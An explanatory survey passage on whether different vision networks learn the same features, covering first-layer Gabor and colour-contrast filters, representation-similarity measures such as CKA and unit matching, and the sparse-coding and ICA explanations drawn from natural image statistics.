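# Recurring features in vision networks, from Gabor filters to high-level units

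## What does it mean for two vision networks to share a feature?

A vision network takes an image as a grid of numbers and turns it, layer by layer, into an output such as a label or a new image. The network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them over many example images until the outputs are good enough. Two networks that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, especially if they also differ in design or training images. Yet researchers keep finding what seem to be the same detectors in different networks, with edge and colour-contrast detectors near the input, then curve and texture detectors, and dog-head or wheel detectors in deeper layers.

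In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned this impression into a general hypothesis they called universality, the idea that analogous features, and analogous circuits of weights connecting them, form across models and tasks. They offered it as speculation and described their evidence, a couple of low-level features that appeared in several architectures, as anecdotal.

Whether the hypothesis holds depends a good deal on what counts as "the same feature", which in turn depends on what the parts of a network compute.

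### Filters, activation maps and receptive fields

A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. In AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that much of this literature uses, a first-layer filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at that spot, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again:

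$$a_j(p) = \phi\Big(b_j + \sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} w_j(\delta, c)\, x(p+\delta, c)\Big)$$

Here $a_j(p)$ is the output of filter $j$ at position $p$, $c$ runs over the channels, $\delta$ runs over the positions within the filter, and $\phi$ is the activation function. A common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The grid of a filter's outputs is called its activation map. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained a version of AlexNet for *Convergent Learning*. Its first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 values.

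A unit, or neuron, is one output channel of a layer. A direction is a weighted combination of units in the same layer. A feature is a property of images that a unit or direction responds to.

The second layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps from the first, the third to the maps from the second, and so on. Each step widens the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a unit's value at one position. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width in closed form:

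$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filters move at each step. Three layers of 3-by-3 filters with stride 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. A stride of 2 in the first of them makes it 11. At the last convolutional stage the width reaches 195 pixels in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, two later and deeper classifiers. These figures flatter the networks somewhat, because pixels near the centre have more paths to the unit than pixels at the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels falls off in a Gaussian bell and that the region which matters in practice is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Even so, a deep unit has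 enough of the image available to respond to a whole object, which a first-layer unit does not.

### Where the units are in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3) and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get the patch embedding. For each coordinate of the embedding, the matrix has one weight for every pixel and colour in the patch, so these weights can be displayed as a small picture, like a convolutional filter. The patch embedding is itself a convolution whose filters move a full patch width at each step.

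After that the resemblance is looser. The network adds a code for each patch's position, then alternates attention layers, which mix information between patches, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each patch separately using the same weights. In the smallest standard model, ViT-Base, the MLP expands a patch's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the GELU activation function, and projects the result back to 768. Researchers usually compare the 3,072 intermediate units with convolutional units. Each unit has a value at every patch, which gives it an activation map, here 14 by 14.

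A ViT has no fixed receptive field, since attention can reach across the whole image from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far it reaches in practice. Even in the lowest layers, some attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) attended to most of the image, while others stayed local. The average attention distance grew with depth. They suggested that the local heads may serve a similar function to early convolutions.

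### Finding out what a unit detects

A unit comes without a label, and there are three common ways to work out what it responds to.

Feature visualisation builds an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The method is valuable because, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues, it separates what causes a unit to fire from what often accompanies the cause. But the raw procedure produces mostly high-frequency noise, so researchers have to add constraints to get a recognisable image. With a strong constraint, such as a second network that has learned what photographs look like, it is hard to tell which parts of the image come from the unit and which from the constraint. The method also tends to yield a single extreme example. For one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, the optimised image looked like the top of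 a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur seemed a better description. The photographs that most activated the unit supported this description, and one of them showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of fur.

The spoon came from the simplest method, which is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These top-activating images show how the unit responds to real inputs, and looking at middling activations as well gives some idea of its range. But when several things appear together in the top images, the images can't show which of them the unit responds to. If every top image shows a dog on a lawn, the unit might detect fur, ears or grass. The images also can't reveal a response to something that the dataset lacks.

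To address that problem, experimenters can use synthetic stimuli, a method from visual neuroscience. They draw images that vary in only one respect, such as the orientation of a curve, and plot the unit's response. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors this way and found that the detectors fired only near the expected orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. However, experimenters must first guess what a unit detects, and the drawings test only that guess. The method also takes much more work for high-level features. For a unit that seemed to detect dog heads, Olah and colleagues proposed rendering a 3D model from different angles.

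Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and feature visualisation produces whiskers and shiny bonnets separately rather than a property they share. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five as directions arranged in a pentagon. These directions interfere with one another, but rarely, because two features are seldom active at once. Superposition makes it harder to compare networks unit by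 unit, because two models may both represent cars while only one of them has a car unit.

### Four senses of "the same feature"

In the strictest sense, two networks share a feature when they have units with similar weights. For instance, both may have first-layer Gabor filters (striped patches that respond to edges) with nearly the same orientation and scale. These weights can be compared directly because both filters act on pixels. Weights in deeper layers of an ordinary convolutional network can't be compared this way, because they act on the previous layer's channels, whose order is arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's units, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so channel 17 in one network needn't correspond to channel 17 in another.

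The other senses of sharing a feature are based on comparing activations. We run both networks on the same $n$ images and record one layer of each in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row per image and a column per unit. We then subtract each column's mean.

A unit-level match requires single units to agree, whatever their order and scale. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between column $x_i$ of one matrix and column $y_j$ of the other:

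$$r(x_i, y_j) = \frac{x_i^\top y_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

To score whole layers, Li and colleagues looked for the one-to-one matching, the pairing that uses every unit exactly once and has the highest total correlation. They also tried a looser method called semi-matching, in which each unit takes its best partner even if another unit has already taken it. If one network has six face units and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with a largely unrelated unit. Semi-matching avoids this, but Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that it makes a layer with very many units look similar to almost anything. Studies of "Rosetta neurons" use a stricter rule and keep only pairs that are each other's best match. None of these rules guarantees that matched units share a feature. Olah and colleagues note that a fur-texture detector and a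 dog-body detector could correlate strongly and yet be importantly different features.

A subspace-level match lets units mix. It asks whether one can reconstruct each unit of the first layer as a weighted sum of units in the second. Linear regression answers this with the share of variance that the best such reconstruction captures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

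The squared double bars with subscript $F$ denote the sum of the squared entries. The score depends on direction, since $Y$ may predict $X$ better than $X$ predicts $Y$. It also requires many images, because regression can fit anything when there are as many independent units as images. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that every measure unaffected by arbitrary invertible linear maps fails in a similar way.

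Representational similarity leaves units out altogether and asks whether the two networks agree about which images are alike. For each network, build an $n$-by-$n$ table of similarities between images, $K$ for one and $L$ for the other, and compare the tables. Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\, h_{LL}}}, \qquad h_{KL} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

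The quantity $h_{KL}$, known as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how far the two tables vary together, and the matrix $H$ subtracts the means. The two terms under the root do the same for each table paired with itself, which removes the effect of overall scale. If the similarity of two images is simply the dot product of their activations, so that $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, the formula reduces to linear CKA:

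$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1. To test similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random starts and used each measure to match layers in one copy to their counterparts in another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. CKA's main weakness is that a few directions with large variance can dominate the score.

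The order from strictest to loosest reflects how much each sense requires of single units. The last two would swap places if ranked by which implies the other, because a perfect linear CKA score implies a perfect linear fit, but not the reverse.

### A layer and its rotation

An example with two units per layer shows how much the measures can disagree. The columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ give the first network's unit values on four images, before the activation function. The second network has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, so $y_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y_2 = (x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt{2}$.

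| Image | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

A rotation preserves all distances between images. A and B are 2 apart in both layers, and A and D are 2.83 apart. Linear CKA is 32/32 = 1. Regression also scores 1, because $x_1 = (y_1 - y_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $x_2$ is a similar combination of $y_1$ and $y_2$. But the best one-to-one matching of units has a mean correlation of only 0.71, so each unit accounts for half the variance of its partner. Correlations can be much lower with more units. If a rotation spreads each of 64 uncorrelated, equally variable units evenly over 64 new ones, no pair has a correlation above 0.125.

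Multiplying $y_1$ by ten doesn't change the unit correlations or the regression score, which is still 1, but CKA drops to 0.71 because the stretch changes which images lie close together.

### Why single units can matter anyway

In a purely linear network, there would be little reason to study individual units, because each layer can undo any rotation applied by the layer before it, leaving the output unchanged.

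The activation function changes this, because it acts on each unit separately. Applying a ReLU to the table above turns the first network's values into (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the four images remain distinct. In the rotated network, B and D both become (0, 0), and no later layer can distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture makes the directions of single units special and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them, though superposition may have the opposite effect. Convolutional units and the MLP units of a transformer have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, does not, so researchers look for ViT "neurons" in the MLPs.

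Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested this experimentally in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They took a small convolutional network that classified the CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer just before its activation function, froze the network up to there and retrained the rest, then repeated this for the next layer. Even after retraining, errors rose about as much as they did when the frozen layers had random weights, and they rose more the deeper the rotation went. This result is compatible with the argument by Kornblith and colleagues that a similarity measure *should* ignore rotations, because their argument concerns the activations a layer passes to the next layer, whose weights can rotate them back.

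Different networks do not necessarily settle on the same special directions. Brown and colleagues matched the units of separately trained networks one to one and found that trained pairs agreed *less* than untrained pairs with random initial weights, except at the narrowest widths. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared dozens of vision models and found unit-level scores significantly above chance, though lower than those for rotations or linear maps. These results are hard to reconcile. The choice of baseline may be part of the reason, since untrained pairs can score surprisingly high.

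## Which filters appear in the first layer of vision networks?

First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so we can view their weights as pictures. In convolutional networks trained on photographs, most of these pictures show either greyscale stripes at a particular angle or soft patches of colour. The striped filters are called Gabor filters, after a formula they resemble to varying degrees.

### The Gabor formula

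A Gabor filter is a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian bell, so that the stripes fade out away from the centre. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the version with a round bell:

$$G(x,y) = A\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) - \psi\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are pixel positions measured from the centre of the filter, $A$ sets the filter's strength, and $\sigma$ is the width of the bell. The angle $\theta$ gives the direction across the stripes, so $\theta = 0$ makes them vertical. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the combined width of one light stripe and one dark stripe. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes under the bell. At phase 0, a light stripe is at the centre with a dark one on each side, and at 90 degrees, the centre falls on the boundary between light and dark.

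The ratio of $\sigma$ to $\lambda$ determines how many stripes are visible. The same study used filters with $\sigma = 2.2$ and $\lambda = 5.66$ pixels and others with $\sigma = 3.13$ and $\lambda = 8$ pixels. The ratio is 0.39 in both cases, so these are the same pattern at two sizes.

Neuroscientists knew the Gabor formula long before anyone found similar filters in AlexNet. Marcelja (1980) and Daugman (1985) showed that it describes the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges of one orientation (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

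### One filter and one edge

Take a filter of 11 by 11 pixels, the size AlexNet uses, with $A = 1$, $\sigma = 2$, $\lambda = 4$, $\theta = 0$ and $\psi = 0$. With these values the cosine is zero in every odd column, which leaves five non-zero weights in the middle row:

| Column $x$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.135 | −0.607 | 1 | −0.607 | 0.135 |

When a vertical edge lies under the filter, with light pixels (value 1) on the left and dark pixels (value 0) on the right, the middle row's response is the sum of its weights on the light side. If the edge is just left of the centre column, that sum is 0.135 − 0.607, or about −0.47. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the centre column also becomes light and the sum rises to 0.53. The other rows hold the same weights scaled down by the bell, so the whole filter's response is about 5 times the middle row's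 in both cases.

| Position of the edge | Filter | After ReLU | Negated filter | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just left of the centre column | −2.35 | 0 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Just right of the centre column | 2.64 | 2.64 | −2.64 | 0 |

Moving the edge by one pixel flips the sign of the filter's response, and the ReLU then sets the negative response to zero. Swapping the light and dark sides of the edge also flips the sign, which exchanges the two rows of responses.

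AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, so a filter can miss an edge that it would detect if it moved one pixel at a time. For the edge in the top row, the neighbouring positions on either side give 0 and −0.39, so the filter misses the edge altogether. A second filter with all its signs reversed detects it, and units in the next layer can then combine the two filters' outputs to respond to the edge in either position.

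Networks do learn such pairs. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, measured them in AlexNet by scaling every filter $w_i$ to unit length and looking for the filter most nearly opposite to it:

$$\mu_i = \min_j\, w_i^\top w_j$$

An exact opposite gives $\mu_i = -1$. In the first layer, the values of $\mu_i$ centred on a clearly negative number, while those for random filters centred very close to zero. This difference shrank with each deeper layer.

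If ReLU makes the pairs necessary, they should disappear with an activation function that keeps both signs. Shang and colleagues built one, called CReLU, which outputs both the positive part of each filter's response and the positive part of the negated response. When they used it in the first four layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the pairing scores in those layers were similar to those of random filters. This network's architecture also differed from AlexNet's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CReLU. But a result on CIFAR-10 supports the same explanation. A CReLU network with half the filters and half the parameters of a ReLU network had an error rate of 8.4%, compared with 9.2% for the ReLU network. The extra filters in the ReLU network apparently mostly supplied missing signs.

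### Stripes and colour blobs

An accident of AlexNet's design made the division between striped and coloured filters unusually easy to see. Its developers split the network across two graphics processors, which each held 48 of the 96 first-layer filters and exchanged data only at certain layers. After training, one processor held mostly filters that were insensitive to colour, in a range of orientations and stripe widths, and the other held mostly colour-specific ones. This happened on every run, whatever the initial weights. The restricted wiring probably explains why the two groups ended up on different processors, but not why both groups exist, since networks without such wiring also have them.

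A colour-contrast detector responds to one colour against a roughly complementary one. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 on blue and −½ on each of red and green. Any shade of grey gives zero, because the three contributions cancel. Blue gives a positive response, and yellow, which is red plus green, gives a negative one. Such a filter doesn't need stripes, and its weights usually change slowly across the patch, so people call it a blob. Some filters put the two colours side by side and respond to the boundary between them.

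The correlation between a filter's weights in different colour channels distinguishes greyscale filters from colour-contrast filters. A greyscale filter has nearly the same weights in all three channels, so the correlation is close to 1. In a colour-contrast filter, the weights in at least one channel are negatively correlated with those in the others.

InceptionV1's first layer has both kinds of filter, but researchers who catalogued the network's units found them messier, with imperfect stripes and impure colour contrasts. They guessed that the training signal had reached the early layers only weakly, since the network predates techniques such as batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and makes deep networks easier to train.

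A lack of batch normalisation can't fully explain noisy filters, because ResNet-34 has it and its filters can look noisy too. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet in the usual way and found noisy, high-frequency patterns among its first-layer filters. They then trained the same architecture on the same photographs to imitate the outputs of another network instead of predicting the labels. That other network had learned from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness. This time the first layer learned smooth greyscale, colour-opponent and Gabor-like filters. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9% to 53.5%, largely because the imitated network was itself a weak classifier. So changing the training target is enough to produce clean Gabor filters, and their presence is not a sign of a better network.

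### The patch embeddings of vision transformers

A vision transformer's patches, 16 or 32 pixels wide, are large enough for striped filters, but published pictures of the patch embedding rarely show its filters individually. Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed the principal components of the filters in a large ViT with 32-pixel patches, whose embedding has 1,024 filters with 3,072 weights each. These components are mutually perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much of the variation among the filters they account for. The leading ones looked like plausible building blocks for the fine structure inside a patch.

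This is a weaker finding than the one for AlexNet, because principal components only describe the subspace that a set of filters spans. Very different sets can span the same subspace, including sets in which no single filter looks like a Gabor. There is also less reason to expect recognizable individual filters here, because the patch embedding feeds the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. No activation function in between removes negative responses, so opposite-sign pairs of filters are unnecessary.

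The components also vary with training. *CLIPPO* (2022) compares the top 30 components of several transformers trained to match images with captions. The models that receive captions as ordinary text have components much like the original ViT's. The CLIPPO model receives captions as pictures of text, and its components contain more horizontal, high-frequency patterns, which increase with the share of rendered text in its training data. These patterns may help represent letters at varying horizontal positions, though the paper presents this as speculation.

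The training method affects the first-layer filters even when the training images are the same. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) compared transformers trained on ImageNet with DeiT III, which uses labels, and DINOv2, which doesn't. The DINOv2 filters had more high-frequency patterns, while the DeiT III filters had clearer patterns. The same difference appeared in standard transformers and in ones with built-in symmetry under rotations and reflections.

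All these comparisons were by eye. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, put numbers on a related property in image generators that learn to recover pictures from noise. They first computed the principal directions of the ImageNet patches themselves. Of the 768 directions in a 16-by-16 patch, the first eight carry 90% of the variance. They then measured how strongly the patch embedding, a matrix $W$, transmits each direction $u_i$:

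$$g_i = \lVert W u_i \rVert^2$$

When the network had to predict the clean image, the leading 64 directions received 61.5% of the total and the last 64 received 0.04%. When it had to predict the "velocity", the clean image minus the noise, the shares were 10.0% and 7.0%. If the first layer treated all directions equally, each group of 64 would receive 8.3%, so the velocity-predicting network's first layer had hardly specialised.

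The second network isn't a good counterexample to regularity in the first layer, because it performed badly. Its score on FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images on which lower is better, was 139.8, against 10.2 for the first. Liang and colleagues also examined three designs that predict velocity successfully by sending the noisy pixels along a separate path, and their patch embeddings again favoured the leading directions. In this small group, the networks that worked had selective first layers, but $g_i$ can't show whether their individual filters look like Gabors.

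### Filters too small for stripes

VGG-16 and many other convolutional networks use 3 by 3 pixel filters from the first layer on. At that size, a Gabor with a phase of 0 reduces to weights like −1, 2, −1 across a row, and one with a phase of 90 degrees to weights like −1, 0, 1. These filters take differences between neighbouring pixels. They still detect edges, but they are too small to show a Gabor's stripes fading towards the sides.

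Fitting the Gabor formula to a 3-by-3 filter wouldn't tell us much either. The formula has five adjustable parameters, or seven if the centre can move, and the filter has only nine weights per colour, so nearly any filter would fit fairly well. An AlexNet filter has 121 weights per colour, so the formula can fit it badly. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) gave a VGG network 7-by-7-pixel filters to make them easier to interpret. They found that the main spatial patterns in the network's first layer differed from the set its later layers share.

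A recent exception to the usual picture comes from small filters on small images. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small convolutional network, with 32 first-layer filters of 3 by 3 pixels, on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Four versions used different learning rules, including backpropagation, the standard one, and a fifth kept its random weights. In all five, the first-layer filters showed patches of opposed colours but no oriented Gabor patterns.

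Leutenegger scored each filter by dividing the highest peak in its Fourier spectrum by the spectrum's mean. The spectrum breaks the filter down into gratings of different frequencies, so a filter dominated by a single grating scores high. The average score was 1.99 (standard deviation 0.52) after backpropagation and 1.73 (standard deviation 0.45) for random weights. The other three learning rules averaged between 1.73 and 1.82. The gap between backpropagation and random weights is about half a standard deviation, so by this score training made the filters barely more Gabor-like, if at all.

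Leutenegger attributes the lack of Gabors to training on CIFAR-10, but the experiment can't clearly separate the effect of the dataset from the effects of filter size and the small number of training images. The untrained network also had colour patches, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Twenty-seven random numbers displayed as nine coloured pixels will often look like one colour against another.

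### How far the claim rests on looking

Most claims that a network has learned Gabor filters come from someone looking at a grid of small pictures of the filters. People are good at spotting stripes, but the display can mislead them. Kihara and colleagues follow the common practice of stretching each filter to the full range of brightness before showing it. This makes a filter with weights near zero, including its noise, look as bold as one that matters a great deal.

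In Kihara and colleagues' results, the appearance of selected filters did not always match measurements across all filters. Besides the network that only imitated the event-camera model, they trained one that learned mostly from the ordinary labels, with some imitation. Selected filters from both looked smoother than those of the standard network. But when they averaged the correlations between neighbouring weights and between colour channels over all filters, only the network trained purely by imitation stood out, while the mixed one was close to the standard network on both measures.

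The available scores also measure different things, none of them quite "Gabor-like". Correlation between neighbouring weights is high for any smooth filter, including a plain blob. The Fourier score doesn't account for a Gabor's bell-shaped envelope, so a grating that runs at full strength to the edges of the filter would score higher than a true Gabor. A third approach compares behaviour instead of weights. Leutenegger's companion study, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), built an artificial bank of Gabor filters with four orientations and three frequencies, and measured how closely each network matched the bank in which images it represented as similar. The early stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored between 0.22 and 0.31, and an untrained small network scored between 0.02 and 0.03. That tenfold difference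 is hard to dismiss, but the two networks differ in architecture as well as training, and the early stage of a ResNet-50 comprises several layers.

Based on these studies, a convolutional network trained on natural photographs, with first-layer filters of about seven pixels or more, will very probably contain oriented greyscale filters and colour-contrast filters, many of them in opposite-sign pairs if a ReLU follows. How clean the filters are depends on the training. For vision transformers, the evidence so far shows that patch embeddings often favour similar patterns as a group, but not that they consist of Gabor filters. A direct test would fit the Gabor formula to every first-layer filter in a large and varied collection of models, including transformers, and report how much of each filter the formula accounts for. None of these studies does that, and each covers only a few models.

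## Why do so many networks learn Gabor-like filters?

There are two main explanations. The filters may simply reflect regularities common to the photographs that networks are trained on. Or the task may be so demanding that few solutions exist, so networks that solve it have to resemble one another. The first explanation is much older and began as a theory about nerves.

### Redundancy in natural images

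Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the unused share of a channel's capacity:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{CT}$$

Here $H$ is the average information in a message, $T$ is the average duration of a message, and $C$ is the greatest rate at which the channel can carry information. A nerve pathway that carries a quarter of the information it could has a redundancy of 0.75.

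Photographs are highly redundant because a pixel usually resembles its neighbours. The power spectrum measures this redundancy by giving the squared strength of an image's gratings at each frequency. *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) and other studies found that power in natural scenes falls roughly as one over frequency squared, so a grating with stripes half as wide has about a quarter of the power.

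### Why correlations between pixels lead to sinusoids

In a large and varied collection of photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends on how far apart they are and in which direction, but hardly at all on where in the image they lie. This property is called stationarity. For a single row of pixels, let $c(d)$ be the covariance of two pixels $d$ places apart. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$, written in complex form, gives:

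$$\sum_q c(p-q)\,e^{i\omega q} = e^{i\omega p}\sum_d c(d)\,e^{-i\omega d} = g(\omega)\,e^{i\omega p}$$

Multiplying a sinusoid by the covariance matrix gives the same sinusoid scaled by $g(\omega)$, the power at that frequency. So sinusoids are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the principal components of the images. For small patches this holds only approximately, because the patch has borders. A sinusoid is equally strong across the whole patch. A localised filter is stronger in one place than in others, and nothing in a covariance that is the same everywhere determines which place that should be.

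Dividing each sinusoid's output by $\sqrt{g(\omega)}$ gives all the outputs equal variance. This is called whitening, and it removes all the redundancy that correlations between pairs of pixels can reveal. But Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, point out that it has many solutions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, a matrix of filters $W$ whitens the images whenever

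$$W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

and if $W$ satisfies this, so does $QW$ for any rotation $Q$. Requiring the filters to be perpendicular to one another gives the sinusoids. Requiring $W$ to be symmetric gives small spots, one pixel wide, each with a surround of the opposite sign. These are as local as a filter can be, and they have no orientation. Gabor-like filters can whiten images too, but nothing in the covariance favours them over the alternatives.

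### What the covariance leaves out

A square wave, which jumps between light and dark, is a sum of sinusoids:

$$\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots$$

A square wave is a sum of sine waves whose power falls as one over frequency squared, as in photographs. These sine waves all cross zero together at every jump. If we shift each one by a random amount, the power spectrum stays the same but the jumps disappear. The covariance carries the same information as the power spectrum, so it can't distinguish the pattern with edges from the one without.

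*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) uses a picture of squiggly lines to show that pairwise pixel statistics can miss lines. Olshausen and Field measured how all pairs of pixels within eight pixels of each other varied together, then built a new image with the same pairwise statistics, which had no lines. When they instead matched the joint distribution of 3-by-3 pixel blocks, short oriented strokes appeared.

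Natural scenes have plenty of this extra structure. In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek found that photographs taken in the woods were strongly non-Gaussian, and that local linear filtering could not make them Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so the covariance misses substantial structure in these photographs.

### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field modelled an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$, called basis functions, with coefficients $a_i$ that change from image to image. They looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

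$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of coefficient $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. They tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ for $S$, with similar results. All three give a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients. With $|x|$, for instance, the penalty is 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71), which have the same total power.

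Training alternates between finding the best coefficients for each image, with the patterns fixed, and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The algorithm also rescales the patterns to keep the variance of every coefficient equal. Otherwise it could lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and enlarging the patterns.

Sparsity favours localised, oriented patterns because they can represent edges with few active coefficients. Suppose an image patch contains one edge, eight pixels long. A code with one coefficient per pixel needs many active coefficients to draw it. A code made of sinusoids also needs many, because the sinusoids have to add up along the edge and cancel everywhere else. A single short, oriented pattern at the right place and angle can represent most of the edge. The same pattern is useful for other images, since edges of that length and angle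 are common.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns, starting from random values, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs. Nearly all the patterns became localised and oriented, and their sizes varied. Each covered a band of frequencies 1.1 octaves wide on average, compared with about 1.5 octaves for simple cells in the visual cortex. Their length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about twice for simple cells.

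### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski reached similar filters by going back to Barlow's idea and asking for more than decorrelation. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for filters whose outputs $u_i$ are statistically independent:

$$p(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \prod_i p_i(u_i)$$

After whitening, only the rotation $Q$ is left to choose. If the images were Gaussian, the whitened data would be spherically symmetric and every rotation would be equally good. But whitened natural images have long tails in some directions, and ICA chooses the rotation that aligns the filters with those directions.

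Bell and Sejnowski trained on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees and leaves. They measured the sparsity of the filters' outputs by kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and high when most values are near zero and a few are very large. The kurtosis was 10.0 for the ICA filters, 4.5 for the symmetric spots and 3.7 for the principal components. So the search for independence also produced sparse outputs. This is partly to be expected, because their algorithm works best when the independent components are sparse.

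Most of their filters were very thin edge detectors, without the range of sizes that Olshausen and Field found. When they ran ICA on Olshausen's images, which he had whitened and smoothed, they got Gabor patches at several scales. The filters' precise shapes therefore depend on both the images and their preprocessing.

### Contrastive learning without a sparsity penalty

AlexNet was trained without a sparsity penalty, as were most later networks. Sparse coding shows that Gabor-like filters describe photographs well, but it doesn't explain why a network trained for something else would learn them.

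Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, worked out an answer for contrastive learning, which uses no labels. It makes altered copies of each image, called augmentations, by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. The network then learns to give two versions of the same image similar outputs and different images different outputs. An alignment term in the loss encourages the similarity, and a uniformity term spreads the outputs out. For their analysis, they replaced the usual uniformity term with one that matches it when the outputs are Gaussian. Training with either term gave almost the same results.

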